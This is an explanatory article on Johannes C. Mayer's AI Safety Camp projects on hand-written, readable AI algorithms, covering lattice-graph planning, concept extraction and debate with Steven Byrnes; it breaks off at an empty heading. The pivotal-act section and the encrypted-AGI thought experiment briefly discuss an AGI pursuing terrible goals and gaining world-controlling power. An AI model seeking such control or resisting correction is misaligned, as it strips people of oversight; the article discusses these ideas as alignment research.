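# Johannes C. Mayer's AI Safety Camp projects

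## Mayer, AI Safety Camp and the idea behind the projects

Johannes C. Mayer is an independent researcher in Germany who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. He led a project called "The science algorithm" at the 2024 AI Safety Camp, a part-time online research programme, and in late 2024 he recruited for a second project, on world models, at the 2025 camp. A world model is a system's internal description of how the world is and how it changes, which the system uses to predict and plan. Mayer's aim in both projects was for people to write the algorithms of intelligence by hand, so that they understand what they have built. Developers today mostly let a training process find those algorithms.

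In his Effective Altruism Forum profile, Mayer says that he spends his time figuring out how intelligence works, and asks to meet technically inclined people who find that problem exciting enough to work on it with him. He came to alignment from game development. In his biography on LessWrong, the web forum where he posts most of his writing, he lists world modelling as his main research interest, along with precise definitions for everyday words such as "wanting", "trying" and "deception". These topics belong to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents, goals, world models and optimisation are.

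He also recruits in person. Mayer recalled asking a web developer at a LessWrong gathering in 2024 why they were not working on alignment, and said the two had since worked together for perhaps 50 hours.

### How a camp project works

AI Safety Camp matches people who have a research idea with people who have time to work on one. Anyone with a project idea and some research experience can apply to be a research lead. If the organisers accept the idea, they help turn it into a workable plan and then advertise it. The lead reads the applications and picks the team, and is then responsible for guiding the work, according to AI Safety Camp's call for the 2024 edition.

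According to Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, project leads apply in September, the organisers help them improve their proposals in October, would-be team members apply in November, and the leads interview applicants and choose their teams in December. The teams then work from mid-January to mid-April. The 2024 edition, the camp's ninth, had more participants (159) and fewer staff (two) than any earlier edition. Linsefors calls the individual feedback on every proposal the biggest bottleneck in the system.

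Each team presents its findings at the end of the camp. When AI Safety Camp (2023) collected summaries from that year's teams at that point, some had published a paper or a post, but most were still working. So a project can complete the camp with little public record besides a proposal and a talk.

The lead's freedom to choose the team matters more for Mayer than for most leads because he has firm views on what alignment researchers need. He later wrote, in a comment on the funding site Manifund about a proposed alignment seminar, that his main difficulty in teaching people was getting them to seriously attempt the hard problems. They would instead work on something tractable that did not matter much, or study linear algebra, which may be difficult but has a clear path. He wanted people to be able to notice their own confusion and stay with a problem that offers no obvious next step.

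### Searching for a program and writing one

The usual way to build an AI system today starts with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on a large table of adjustable numbers called weights. At first the weights are random and the network's output is useless. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then improves them. It takes a small batch of examples, measures the network's error on them, works out how the error would change if each weight moved a little, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

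$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ is the table of weights, $L(w)$ is the error on the batch, $\nabla L(w)$ contains the slopes of the error with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ is the step size. The procedure repeats this step many times.

A competent programmer can write that loop in a dozen lines and understand all of them. For a large model, the loop produces billions of numbers, which together amount to a program that no person wrote. Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* likewise describes machine learning as a search over computer programs. It contrasts this with ordinary programming, where one has to understand a task in detail before writing instructions for it. The search is attractive because it removes that requirement, which Mayer wants to restore.

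In *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, Mayer proposes instead to design the algorithms directly, so that people can reason about the resulting system. The central piece would be a world-modelling algorithm, a fixed program that builds and updates the world model. It would learn facts about things like tyres and trees from observation, rather than having people enter them by hand. Only the world model would change as the program ran. The advantage of such a non-self-modifying program is that whatever people prove or understand about its code remains true however much the system learns.

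### What one can read off quicksort

Mayer's favourite comparison is quicksort, a standard method for putting a list in order. Here is a short version in the programming language Python:

```
def quicksort(xs):
    if len(xs) <= 1:
        return xs
    pivot, rest = xs[0], xs[1:]
    smaller = [x for x in rest if x < pivot]
    larger  = [x for x in rest if x >= pivot]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
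```

The program takes the first item as a "pivot", puts the remaining items into two piles according to whether they are smaller than the pivot, sorts each pile the same way, and joins the pieces.

Without running these seven lines, a reader can work out that they sort every list of numbers correctly. Every number in `rest` is either smaller than the pivot or not, so it lands in exactly one pile, and the last line puts the pivot back once. The output is therefore the input rearranged, with nothing lost or duplicated. Each pile is shorter than the original list, so the process must end. Everything to the left of the pivot is smaller than it and nothing to the right is, so the result is in order as long as the piles are, and the same reasoning applied to the piles shows that they are.

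A reader can also see the program's weaknesses in the code. When the list is already sorted, the first item is the smallest, so one pile is empty and the other holds all the remaining items. The same thing happens at every later step. For 1,000 different numbers, the program compares an item with a pivot 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 times, while even splits would need about 8,000 comparisons. The code shows both the cause, which is the use of `xs[0]` as the pivot, and one remedy, which is to pick the pivot at random.

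One commenter who had interviewed many software developers told Mayer that probably fewer than 5% of them really understand quicksort, including its bad cases. Mayer admitted that he did not know how the bad cases arise. He thought he could derive them from the code alone within an hour, then added that an hour might not be enough and that it would make an interesting test. "Readable" here means that someone who makes the effort will understand the program, and even a tiny program takes real effort.

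Suppose someone trains a network to sort lists of eight numbers, with a single middle layer of 64 neurons (units that each combine their inputs into one number). It has 1,024 weights connecting its layers. A reader can tell from the table of weights that the network takes eight numbers and returns eight, and how many multiplications a run takes. The reader can't tell whether the numbers that come out are the same ones that went in, because no entry in the table does the job of the line that puts the pivot back. Testing the network on a million lists shows only how it does on those lists.

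Many different tables of weights can describe the same algorithm. Mayer points out that swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes how the weights look but leaves the algorithm the same in the relevant sense. A middle layer of 64 neurons can be ordered in 64 factorial ways, roughly 10 to the power 89, and every ordering computes the same thing. He once considered forcing networks into a standard order, for example by sorting neurons by the sum of their incoming weights, so that people could learn to recognise algorithms by eye in pictures of the weights, but he lists that project as shelved.

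Mayer claims that one could build a large system from components, and those from smaller components, until each piece is a short set of instructions with one specific job. A person who understands a piece could then work out how it behaves inside the module that uses it, then how that module behaves inside a larger one, and so on up to the whole system. He says this would provide, without extra work, most of what interpretability research tries to recover from trained networks. He does not suggest that a general AI would fit on a page.

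Mayer argues that such a program exists by asking how neural networks and human brains could build accurate models of the world if there were no step-by-step instructions for doing so. This is a good argument against the view that such a program is impossible in principle. It is much weaker evidence that the instructions are short, or that they divide into pieces a person can follow. A trained network is already a set of explicit instructions, but most of it is an enormous table.

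Mayer estimated that he had talked to between 20 and 40 people in alignment research without meeting anyone who was pursuing this. But at the 2023 camp, a team led by Robert Kralisch examined "inherently interpretable architectures" and judged them promising. In the summary that AI Safety Camp published, the team named time as the main bottleneck and thought the case for these architectures would grow stronger if people could safely automate more of the manual labour of scaling them up.

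Mayer starts by asking which abilities any very capable system would need, then looks for a concrete way to implement them. The first ability on his list is building a world model. He wants to constrain the model's form so that its structure is always similar and people only have to study its contents. In his example, if the world contains several agents, the model should describe "agent" once and refer to that description wherever needed.

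He contrasts this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. Solomonoff induction can also reuse a description, but it doesn't select which facts are worth keeping. Given enough data about a gun, it would eventually predict how a banana stuffed into the muzzle will splatter, whereas a system with limited memory would do better to store the fact that guns kill.

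### Why outward behaviour is not enough

Mayer uses a thought experiment to answer the possible objection that nobody needs to read the program if its behaviour is predictable. The thought experiment is about expected utility maximisation, a standard way of describing agents. An expected utility maximiser gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

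Mayer imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, running on a remote server under homomorphic encryption. This kind of encryption lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. The server turns a scrambled input into a scrambled output, and only the holder of the key can read either. The AI's entire computation is scrambled in this way. Mayer also assumes that an observer is beyond the AI's reach, since otherwise the observer would probably be dead.

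With enough observations, the observer could model the AI as maximising some utility function and predict its choices very well. If the model revealed that the AI was pursuing something terrible, the observer would need to change the computation to give it a different goal, but they could not find such a change however closely they studied the scrambled operations. Mayer concludes that the utility model can be useful but is incomplete, because it leaves out the knowledge needed to repair the system.

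The argument seems right but limited, because ordinary networks are not encrypted. Developers can inspect every weight, and they can change a network's behaviour by training it further, without understanding the weights. But they can't check, by reading the network, that the new behaviour rests on the aims they wanted. Trained networks therefore fall somewhere between an encrypted AI and a fully readable one, and researchers could make AI more readable by learning to read networks as well as by replacing them. Other alignment researchers also dispute whether readable code would make AI safer overall.

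### Pivotal acts

Mayer wants to align his system to a single narrow task that would be enough to prevent catastrophe, rather than give it a full set of human values. He calls this a "pivotal act". *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (Mayer, 2023) defines the term as an act that takes humanity out of the danger of existential catastrophe and into a position from which it can flourish. Above all, the act must ensure that nobody builds a misaligned AGI. The definition does not depend on how the act does this, so eating ten bananas in sixty seconds would be a pivotal act if it had that effect.

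Mayer wrote the post out of frustration. He says many people hear "pivotal act" and think of somebody deploying an AGI to take over the world. He describes two prominent people in or near the field who disliked the idea for that reason. Both talked about the danger of letting a powerful AI loose, but neither said how they would stop everyone else from building a misaligned one. Mayer worries that when they rejected the term, they also stopped considering that problem.

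Mayer partly agrees with the people he criticises. He accepts that keeping the world in a state where no misaligned AGI can arise takes a great deal of control over the world, but he argues that the alternatives need it too. Effective regulation would require a very powerful regulator. A breakthrough in understanding neural networks might help, but it would not by itself stop anyone from building misaligned AGI.

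The control need not sit in one place. Mayer imagines an article so clear and so catchy that everyone capable of building an AGI reads it and understands alignment too well to build a misaligned one by accident. The controlling structure would then be spread over all the readers' heads. (He remarked afterwards that before writing the post he had himself assumed that a pivotal act must put somebody in power.)

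Another reader objected that "act" suggests a single dramatic step, when many small steps might well reduce the risk. Mayer replied that one can call any sequence of steps one action, so a plan spread over many years can qualify. The plan must have a very high probability of success, and people can be wrong about whether a given plan does.

For his own research, Mayer gives the example of uploading a human, which means copying a person's mind into a computer, where it might run a million times faster than a brain and be able to copy and edit itself. Such a person could probably solve alignment, or else gain enough control to hold off the danger directly. A reader of the post asked who that person should be. Mayer agreed that one would have to be very careful, and said there were fewer than ten people he would be really confident in uploading.

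## The Science Algorithm, 2024: the proposal and the planning method it published

In late 2023 AI Safety Camp advertised "The science algorithm" as one of four projects under the heading Agent Foundations. The other three investigated agents and minds. Alex Altair, for example, wanted to know whether a system that reliably reaches its goals in many environments must contain parts that model the world and make plans, whereas Mayer proposed to write such a system.

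Mayer's goal appears in *AISC 2024* (2023), a list of project summaries that Nicky Pochinkov, who led another project, compiled to help applicants browse the projects. Pochinkov warned that the summaries were "lossy", that most project leads had not yet reviewed them, and that they might misstate the skills a project needed. The warning matters little for the goal, which is given almost exactly in Mayer's own words.

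Mayer had published the introduction to his full proposal in *The Science Algorithm AISC Project*, a post that LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* page dates to 13 November 2023. In it he says he wants to do himself what SGD does in modern deep learning. Ideally, he would write down the entire system as a non-self-modifying program, much as one can write down quicksort. He wants to avoid an automatic search because it is hard to tell whether a program it finds is misaligned, and hard to push the search reliably towards programs that are, say, honest or corrigible (ready to let people correct them). If an alignment problem came up while he was designing the system by hand, he would change whatever caused it instead of patching over it.

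This was an enormous goal for a small part-time team with three months, even though the system only had to make a pivotal act possible. The post links to the rest of the proposal, a Google document with sections on background, directions Mayer wanted to explore, and a concrete plan "mainly for the beginning" of the camp.

According to Pochinkov's summary, Mayer was looking for two or three people who could come up with ideas, judge them and carry them out without constant oversight, and who would challenge him when he said something questionable. They would need to write programs of hundreds of lines and to reimplement or invent algorithms. They needed only basic mathematics, such as knowing what symbols like ∑ and ∧ mean and being able to prove simple statements. The summary does not list experience with neural networks, which many of the camp's other technical projects called for. Mayer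 himself told people to look at his application questions, and said that anyone excited by the kind of reasoning they required was probably a good fit.

No public list of the team's members has been found, so it is unclear who joined him or how many people did. One probably existed at the time, since Linsefors' closing post, *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, directed readers to a page with outputs, recordings and contact details for all the teams.

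The teams presented their findings on the weekend of 27 and 28 April 2024. According to the announcement, *AI Safety Camp final presentations*, the organisers recorded each ten-minute talk, some projects had changed, and a few had fallen through. Mayer's project was presented, but he said the talk covered only a tiny part of his previous three months' work, and pointed to a post about planning. That post is the best evidence of what the project produced, though the rest of the work may have looked quite different.

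### A sandwich in 100 dimensions

*Vector Planning in a Lattice Graph* uses the example of getting to a sandwich. Mayer represents the world as a lattice graph, a regular grid of points, or vertices, with edges between points one step apart. Each vertex is a complete state of the world, and each edge is a move from one state to another. A plan is a sequence of edges from the current state to the one with the sandwich.

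The standard way to find a shortest plan is breadth-first search. It visits every state one move from the start, then every state two moves away, and so on, recording how it reached each one. When it reaches the sandwich, it follows those records back to the start. The running time grows with the number of vertices plus the number of edges, so the search is fast on any grid small enough to draw on a whiteboard.

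Then Mayer considers a grid with 100 dimensions and ten points along each side. One can picture it as a machine with 100 dials, each with ten settings. A state is a setting of all the dials, and a move turns one dial by one notch. There are $10^{100}$ states. Mayer assumes a computer that gets through a billion states a second, so visiting all of them would take

$$\frac{10^{100}}{10^{9}\times 3.16\times 10^{7}} \approx 3\times 10^{83}\ \text{years}$$

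where $3.16\times 10^{7}$ is the number of seconds in a year. The universe is about $1.4\times 10^{10}$ years old.

Yet no two states are more than 900 moves apart. Turning a dial from one end to the other takes nine moves, and opposite corners of the grid differ by that much on all 100 dials.

Breadth-first search can stop as soon as it finds the sandwich, so it does not always have to cover the whole grid. This helps less than one might hope. Suppose the search starts in a corner:

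| Moves to the sandwich | States within that distance | Time at a billion states a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97 million | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 | 47 trillion | 13 hours |
| 15 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 76 years |
| 900 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 3 × 10⁸³ years |

A fifteen-move plan is short, but a search that uses no information about the shape of the grid would take a lifetime to find it.

### Subtracting instead of searching

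Mayer's solution is to use the graph's shape. He writes that a two-dimensional grid is an obvious candidate for placing on a plane with coordinates. An assignment of coordinates to the points of a graph is called an embedding. Subtracting the start's coordinates from the goal's gives a displacement vector, which is the direction and distance from start to goal. In 100 dimensions this takes 100 subtractions.

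To turn the displacement vector into a plan, Mayer picks the edge that lines up best with it, moves along that edge, updates the vector and repeats. On a grid, the best-aligned edge is always the one along the vector's largest remaining component. If two edges are equally good, he takes the one counterclockwise of the vector.

If the start is at (1,1) and the sandwich is at (4,3), the displacement is (4 − 1, 3 − 1) = (3,2), or three steps right and two steps up.

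| Position | Displacement left | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (3,2) | right |
| (2,1) | (2,2) | up (tie) |
| (2,2) | (2,1) | right |
| (3,2) | (1,1) | up (tie) |
| (3,3) | (1,0) | right |
| (4,3) | (0,0) | none |

Without the update, the displacement would stay at (3,2), every step would go right, and the plan would continue past the sandwich.

A five-step plan is the shortest possible here. Each move changes one coordinate by one, so it can reduce the total distance left, $|d_1| + |d_2| + \dots + |d_n|$, by at most one, and no plan can have fewer moves than the total at the start. Mayer's method reduces the total by exactly one with every move, because a complete grid always has the edge it needs. The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. The method makes 900 moves between opposite corners of the 100-dimensional grid and compares 100 components before each move. At a billion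 operations a second, those 90,000 comparisons take about a tenth of a millisecond.

The proof doesn't use the rule about picking the largest component. Any order of three moves right and two moves up works, and all ten such orders are equally short. One commenter pointed out that on a directed grid, where one can travel along each edge in only one direction, any edge is as good as any other as long as the goal remains reachable afterwards.

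If the grid has gaps, the method can loop forever even when a plan exists. Suppose the example's grid has five rows, and a wall removes every edge between the third and fourth columns except the one in the top row. The plan goes as before until it reaches (3,3), where the wall blocks the way right. The edges up and down are equally good, so by the tie rule it goes up to (3,4). The displacement is now (1,−1). The way right is still blocked, and the edge that lines up best leads back down to (3,3). The method then repeats these two steps forever. A nine-step plan exists through the gap in the top row, and breadth-first search would find it after looking at no more than 25 points.

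Most planning problems that people care about have walls of this kind. For example, a door won't open until it is unlocked, like a dial that won't turn until another is at the right setting. Standard methods such as A* search already combine coordinates with a record of alternative routes, so obstacles don't trap them, but they can visit very many states when there are many obstacles. Mayer's method is fast because it never reconsiders a step, which is safe only on a grid without gaps.

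### Debugging a program that does not exist yet

Before he wrote the post, Mayer made a video to check that he understood the algorithm. He describes the technique in *Whiteboard Program Traceing*. Programmers often debug code by stepping through it one line at a time and watching how the variables change. Mayer does this before there is any code, by drawing a data structure on a whiteboard and walking through what the algorithm would do to it for one particular input. He needs only a very rough idea of the algorithm to start, and usually does the trace to work out the details.

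In the video he draws a graph and describes its properties, then draws the same graph with coordinates on every node. He explains the general problem of planning from one node to another and marks a start and a target as a specific case. He then runs breadth-first search by hand, drawing squiggly edges in the order the search would follow them. Next he shows how to calculate a displacement vector and explains how this vector represents all possible plans.

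Mayer admits he was somewhat confused at this last step. He talks at length about the vector representing every possible path, an idea that came to him while he was recording. He never gives an exact procedure for turning the vector into a plan, but the post does.

The idea is nearly right. The vector (3,2) stands for all ten shortest routes in the example, because it fixes the number of steps along each axis but not their order. Between opposite corners of the 100-dimensional grid, 100 numbers stand for about $10^{1714}$ equally short plans. But they leave out longer plans that wander and still arrive. A reader of the planning post raised a related point about its claim on the maximum length of a plan. Mayer agreed that zigzag plans can be longer and corrected the text.

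Mayer also left the algorithm that embeds the graph out of his trace and drew only its result. This is easy to do on a whiteboard, where anyone can see a grid's coordinates by eye, but a computer that has only a list of vertices and edges can't see them.

### Where the coordinates come from

Mayer acknowledges this in the post. He announces that the problem is solved, then retracts the claim and lists what is missing. Nobody can store a graph with $10^{100}$ vertices, as the observable universe has only around $10^{80}$ atoms. The method also assumes the embedding is already available, and computing one is not trivial unless the edges carry regular labels (such as "one step along axis 57"). Even with unlimited memory, computing the embedding one vertex at a time would take as long as the search it was meant to replace.

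One reader thought it would be enough to look at the nodes around the current position or the goal, without embedding the whole graph, as long as one could estimate the direction from one to the other. The reader called this "basically gradient descent", although the project set out to do without SGD. The suggestion solves the storage problem, but the coordinates were mainly meant to provide that estimate of direction.

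The commenter faul_sname made a stronger claim, which assumes that one can only list the edges that leave a node, follow an edge, and check whether two nodes are the same. The edges of a given node always come in the same order, but one cannot infer the order at other nodes from it, so the first edge might point along axis 57 at one node and along axis 22 at the next. faul_sname claimed that one could still write a function that takes any node and returns its coordinates in a consistent system, with a probability of being correct as close to 1 as desired, in far fewer than $10^{100}$ steps.

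Mayer asked whether this function wasn't just the embedding, in which case faul_sname was assuming the thing that was missing. He agreed that planning is easy with the function and that one could probably do better than $10^{100}$ steps, but he did not see how the proposal helped. faul_sname called it a beautiful little puzzle and asked whether Mayer wanted the solution, a hint, or the chance to work it out himself.

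The sketch below is not faul_sname's solution, but it suggests that the claim is right. As in faul_sname's version of the problem, the grid is directed: every edge lowers one coordinate by one, and the point with no outgoing edges is the origin. Imagine a walker at (3,2) who can't see any coordinates, only two edges. They lead to (2,2) and (3,1). The walker looks one step further:

- from (2,2), edges lead to (1,2) and (2,1)
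- from (3,1), edges lead to (2,1) and (3,0)

The point (2,1) turns up twice because the walker can lower the two coordinates in either order. When two different neighbours lead to the same point, reaching it takes one step along each of two axes. The point (1,2) turns up only once, through (2,2), so the step to it must follow the same axis as the step to (2,2). The walker can therefore tell which way is straight on without any labels.

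After moving to (2,2), the walker repeats the test to find the point after (1,2), which is (0,2). On the next test, it finds no further point in a straight line. It has found three steps in that line, so the coordinate on that axis is 3. In 100 dimensions, the walker checks at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 points two steps away in each test, and needs at most 900 tests to read off all the coordinates. The total is at most nine million look-ups, which would take about a hundredth of a second at the speed Mayer assumed.

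To subtract one node's coordinates from another's, the walker also has to know which axis is which at both nodes. To identify an axis, it first moves along all the others until their coordinates are zero, using the doubled points to keep track of the chosen axis after each sideways step. It then walks straight down the chosen axis to the origin. The last point before the origin is the same wherever the walk began, so that point can identify the axis.

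According to faul_sname, the solution works only if every node belongs to the lattice, the lattice is fairly small in each dimension, and it has boundaries instead of wrapping around. The sketch needs the same conditions. On a grid that wraps around, the straight walk would never end, and on a very long one it would take too long. A missing edge can also make the test give the wrong result. Without the edge from (3,1) to (2,1), for example, (2,1) turns up only once and looks like a straight continuation when it is a turn.

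Mayer seems to have been too pessimistic about complete lattices, where a few million local look-ups can replace the impossible computation. This works because the walker already knows that the graph is a complete grid. But his reply concerned a more general case, in which someone is given a set of vertices and edges and has to find an embedding that makes planning easy. A system that learns about the world from observation would have to discover the world's regularities for itself, and Mayer made this the subject of his next project, on extracting structure from states and the transitions between them.

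## The project for the 2025 camp: finding structure in a world model

Mayer advertised his second project in the post *Goal: Understand Intelligence* and asked readers to apply through the camp's website. Applications for the 2025 camp closed on 17 November 2024, so the post dates from that autumn. AI Safety Camp listed the project as "Understand Intelligence", again in the category Agent Foundations, and used the text of the post as the summary.

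The overall aim was the same as in 2024, but this time Mayer also stated a "current focus". He wanted to model a world so that one could extract useful high-level actions, such as "grab object", from the transitions between states, and useful concepts, such as "tree", from the states.

A commenter on the post described a mistake people make in this area. People explain how a mind gets a sofa through a doorway by listing separate faculties for recognising the sofa, rotating its shape and moving the arms, but they never ask where the concept of a sofa came from. Mayer agreed, and expected that most early AI researchers had made this mistake. He said his main problem was how a mind can construct a model of the world.

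### Three trees

Mayer's summary contains no worked case, so the trees below and the robot hand after them are illustrations and not his. Suppose a program sees this picture, in which `#` is a filled cell:

```
###.......###
.#...###...#.
.#....#....#.
......#......
```

Recording the picture cell by cell takes 15 entries, one for each filled cell. The program can instead store the shape of a tree once, as five cells measured from its top left corner, and then the three positions of that corner. This takes 8 entries and loses no information.

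The program doesn't have to be told about trees. It can try different ways of dividing up the picture and keep the one with the fewest entries. Here it would choose the single tree as its template, because the alternatives need more entries. Using only the three-cell crown takes 12 entries: three for the crown, three for its positions and six for the trunks. Using the first and last trees together as one ten-cell template takes 16, which is more than using no template at all.

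In general, a pattern of $k$ cells that occurs $n$ times takes $kn$ entries when written out and $k + n$ with a template. The saving is

$$kn - (k + n) = (k-1)(n-1) - 1$$

For the trees this is 4 × 2 − 1 = 7. A template takes up more space than it saves if its pattern occurs only once, and exactly as much as it saves if a two-cell pattern occurs twice.

The saved memory is probably the smaller benefit. Once "tree" has an entry of its own, the program can attach to it whatever it learns, for example that nothing can walk through a tree. If it learns this by bumping into the first tree, it can steer around the other two. (It will also be wrong about all three at once if the first tree was unusual.)

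### From moves to actions

The same trick works on sequences of moves. For example, a robot hand above a row of cells might have six moves: left, right, down, up, open and close. The hand is open, and a sandwich lies two cells to the right. To bring the sandwich back to where the hand started, the hand makes the moves right, right, down, close, up, left, left, down, open, up.

Suppose the program has a record of many such errands, and "down, close, up" appears in it repeatedly. The program can store those three moves once, under the name "grab". Five occurrences take 15 entries when written out and 8 with the name, as with the trees. If the program also gives "down, open, up" the name "put down", the ten-move plan shrinks to six steps: right, right, grab, left, left, put down.

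Shorter plans are much easier to find. There are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, sequences of ten moves. With the two named actions, the program has eight choices at each step, but there are only $8^6$ = 262,144 sequences of six steps, about 230 times fewer. The names also enlarge the search when the best plan consists of six plain moves, from 46,656 sequences to 262,144. The program should therefore name only the sequences it will use often.

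"Down, close, up" only works as "grab object" when there is an object under the hand. So the program also has to record when the action works (the hand is empty and an object lies directly below) and what it changes (the object is now in the hand). It needs the concept of an object to do this, and that concept belongs to the states. The transitions are also good evidence of what the objects are, since cells that leave the ground together when the hand goes up presumably belong to one object. This may be why Mayer put actions and concepts into a single question.

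### Trees that do not match

Real trees, unlike those in the picture, are not identical. *An introduction to modular induction*, a LessWrong post, deals with this difficulty. Its author thanks Mayer for "many discussions on related topics", but began the work at MATS, another programme for alignment researchers, and not at the camp. The post addresses half of Mayer's question, how to find concepts within a state, and explains why each of the several answers its author tried went wrong.

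Mayer wanted a world model made of parts that people can recognise, and began with a static, fully visible world. The first method was the one used on the trees above, but templates could also contain other templates. Mayer applied it to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change according to simple local rules. The method would search every possible description of the grid and keep the shortest. Mayer thought this might work for patterns that do not change, as long as the copies are exact. But there are four ways to build one of these patterns, a "beehive with tail", and the method would treat them as unrelated. It fails completely on oak trees, because no two oaks match atom for atom.

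The second method allowed approximate copies. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(x)$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when it receives $y$ as input, so it is small when $x$ is easy to make out of $y$. If $P$ is a typical oak and $I_1, I_2, \dots$ are the actual oaks, the cost of the concept "oak" is

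$$K(P) + \sum_i \big( K(I_i \mid P) + c_i \big)$$

where $c_i$ covers details such as the position of each oak. The program pays once for the typical oak and then a little for the peculiarities of each tree. The search looks for the set of concepts that describes the whole world at the lowest total cost.

Unfortunately, the solution with the shortest total description is probably a single concept whose typical example and only instance are both the entire world. Describing the world given a copy of it takes almost no extra information, so the total length is about $K(\text{world})$. Dividing the world into oaks and other things can't make the description shorter, because one big program can share its code among everything it describes. The author tried many repairs, and none worked.

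The third method limited the size of each concept. A concept was now a small function that produces an instance from an argument. For example, an "oak leaf" function might return an average leaf when given no argument and stranger leaves when given longer arguments. Functions could call simpler functions, so large things would have to be built up from smaller ones. This method has a loophole too, because one of the functions could be an interpreter for a programming language and take a description of the whole world as its argument, which has no size limit. The author did not want to limit the arguments, because some parts of the world may be complicated lumps that need a long description. A very low limit on the functions would not be safe either, because several of them might form an interpreter together.

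These failures are relevant to Mayer's project because the tree example also relied on choosing the shortest description. That rule picked out the tree when the program could use only templates and positions, but it favoured one enormous lump when the program could use any computation. Most of the difficulty is therefore in deciding what form a description may take.

Solomonoff induction has the same problem. Mayer wants a world model whose structure is similar every time, and a preference for short programs does not guarantee that. According to the modular induction post, the programs Solomonoff induction finds would probably be even harder to interpret than the huge arrays of numbers in today's AI systems, and searching over Python programs instead would probably not help much.

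### Choosing what to forget

That post abandons the third method too, and tentatively suggests that the solution may be to throw away uninteresting detail instead of compressing the world. Mayer's example of the gun and the banana concerns the same problem.

According to *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, a program's weight in Solomonoff induction falls exponentially with its length. In the usual version, each additional bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. But a program keeps any weight only if it outputs the data so far exactly. If the data include a splattered banana, the program must reproduce the exact splatter, even if nobody cares about that detail.

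Mayer imagines a world model that has to fit into $n$ bits of memory. He asks how to find the model that gives its owner the most power over the world, by which he means the ability to reach the greatest number of states. He says people can judge this to some extent by asking themselves which knowledge would be most useful to learn or worst to forget.

Suppose the program that saw the three trees has room for only six entries, so it can keep the three positions or the five-cell shape, but not both. If it has to cross this grid, the positions are worth more, because they show roughly where not to go. If it is about to move to a different wood, it should keep the shape. The better choice depends on what the program has to do next, which Mayer's criterion at least addresses and the number of entries saved does not.

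However, the criterion's result depends on how one counts states. Someone who knew exactly how bananas splatter could produce a vast number of different splatters on purpose. If each counts as a separate state, then this knowledge, which Mayer considers nearly useless, lets them reach more states than almost any other knowledge would. To get the intended answer, one has to count all splatters as more or less the same state, which requires already knowing which differences matter. Mayer puts the criterion forward as a question and does not say how to count states.

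The choice of test world also matters. One commenter on the modular induction post pointed out that in real physics one can often ignore microscopic details and, for example, predict a good deal about a gas from its temperature and pressure without tracking its molecules. Such averages are of little use in the Game of Life. A researcher using such a world can study exact patterns cleanly, but may learn little about which details can safely be ignored.

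### The team and its results

The project ran, and AI Safety Camp lists the team as "Johannes G. Mayer", Gustaf Graf and Negar Arj in its results from the 2025 camp. The middle initial is almost certainly a mistake, since the first name and the subject both fit Johannes C. Mayer. A different researcher, Matthias G. Mayer, had proposed the next project in the original listing, on a mathematical framework for working out causes.

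The team's one-sentence summary describes the project as "conceptual and theoretical progress on efficient modelling and pattern learning" in environments that are simple, open-ended and computable (a program can calculate what happens in them). This fits the question Mayer had advertised, but the summary gives no checkable result and does not identify the environments or any algorithm. No paper or post by the team has turned up.

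Abram Demski's project at the same camp, also theoretical, produced more than Mayer's. It was about when one agent can trust another. The team recorded a series of talks Demski gave, and two members became co-authors of his paper. Mayer's team was small, and the camp asks members to commit at least ten hours a week, or about 130 hours each over three months. That is enough time to make progress on a toy world but very little for a problem Mayer calls very hard.

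Mayer is not among the project leads on AI Safety Camp's published list for the 2026 camp. The list does not include team members, so he may have joined somebody else's project.

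## Would understandable code make AI safer? The objections and Mayer's replies

Mayer's recruiting post for the 2025 camp started a long argument. Most of the criticism came from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who expects powerful AI to work more like a human brain than like today's language models. He agreed that understanding intelligence would be very useful for technical alignment research, but denied that it would make a good outcome more likely. Mayer's long replies to him appear on LessWrong in *All of Johannes C. Mayer's Comments + Replies*.

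### Readable code, unreadable contents

Byrnes first argued that programmers can't type every fact, such as "tyres are black", into the source code because there are far too many. The system would have to learn them from unlabelled data instead, and it would end up with a giant store of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". The AI's goals would refer to those entities, so people would struggle to tell what the goals meant or how the AI would apply them in new circumstances.

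Mayer's design takes the second option. He replied that even such a store would be a lot of progress, because people don't understand the internal structures of neural networks at all. He accepted that a world model would be hard to read because of its size, and that the labels would take extra work to get. But he thought that someone who understood the world-modelling algorithm could make it build models of a particular shape. He compared this to telling C programmers not to use "goto", a command that jumps to another place in the program. Programs that follow this rule are easier to understand, even though the rule doesn't mention human minds or the purpose of any program.

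Byrnes thought that how an AI stores connections had little to do with alignment. He argued that it matters enormously whether an AI advises people or manipulates them, but that studying how it stores connections won't teach anyone to tell the two apart. He suggested a test that needs no new algorithm, which is to assume that the world model is a Bayes net, a well-known structure that links variables by probabilities, and spend as long as you like working out what this implies for alignment. He guessed that it would imply "very little".

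Mayer also said that the system that builds the world model should ideally have no unlabelled parameters, meaning numbers that nobody can match to anything in the world. Only the model it built would contain them. Byrnes answered that machine learning already works like this. People write and understand the code that trains and runs a language model, and only the weights are inscrutable.

This is a serious problem for Mayer's case, because it means readable learning code is not enough. A reader can conclude almost nothing from SGD's update rule about what a trained network contains. Mayer's algorithm would have to let a reader conclude more from its code about the models it will build. His wish that a model describe "agent" only once is the right kind of constraint, but it doesn't concern the system's aims. He admitted that understanding intelligence would not directly tell him which constraints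 would make a model safe.

### Clock arithmetic and image classifiers

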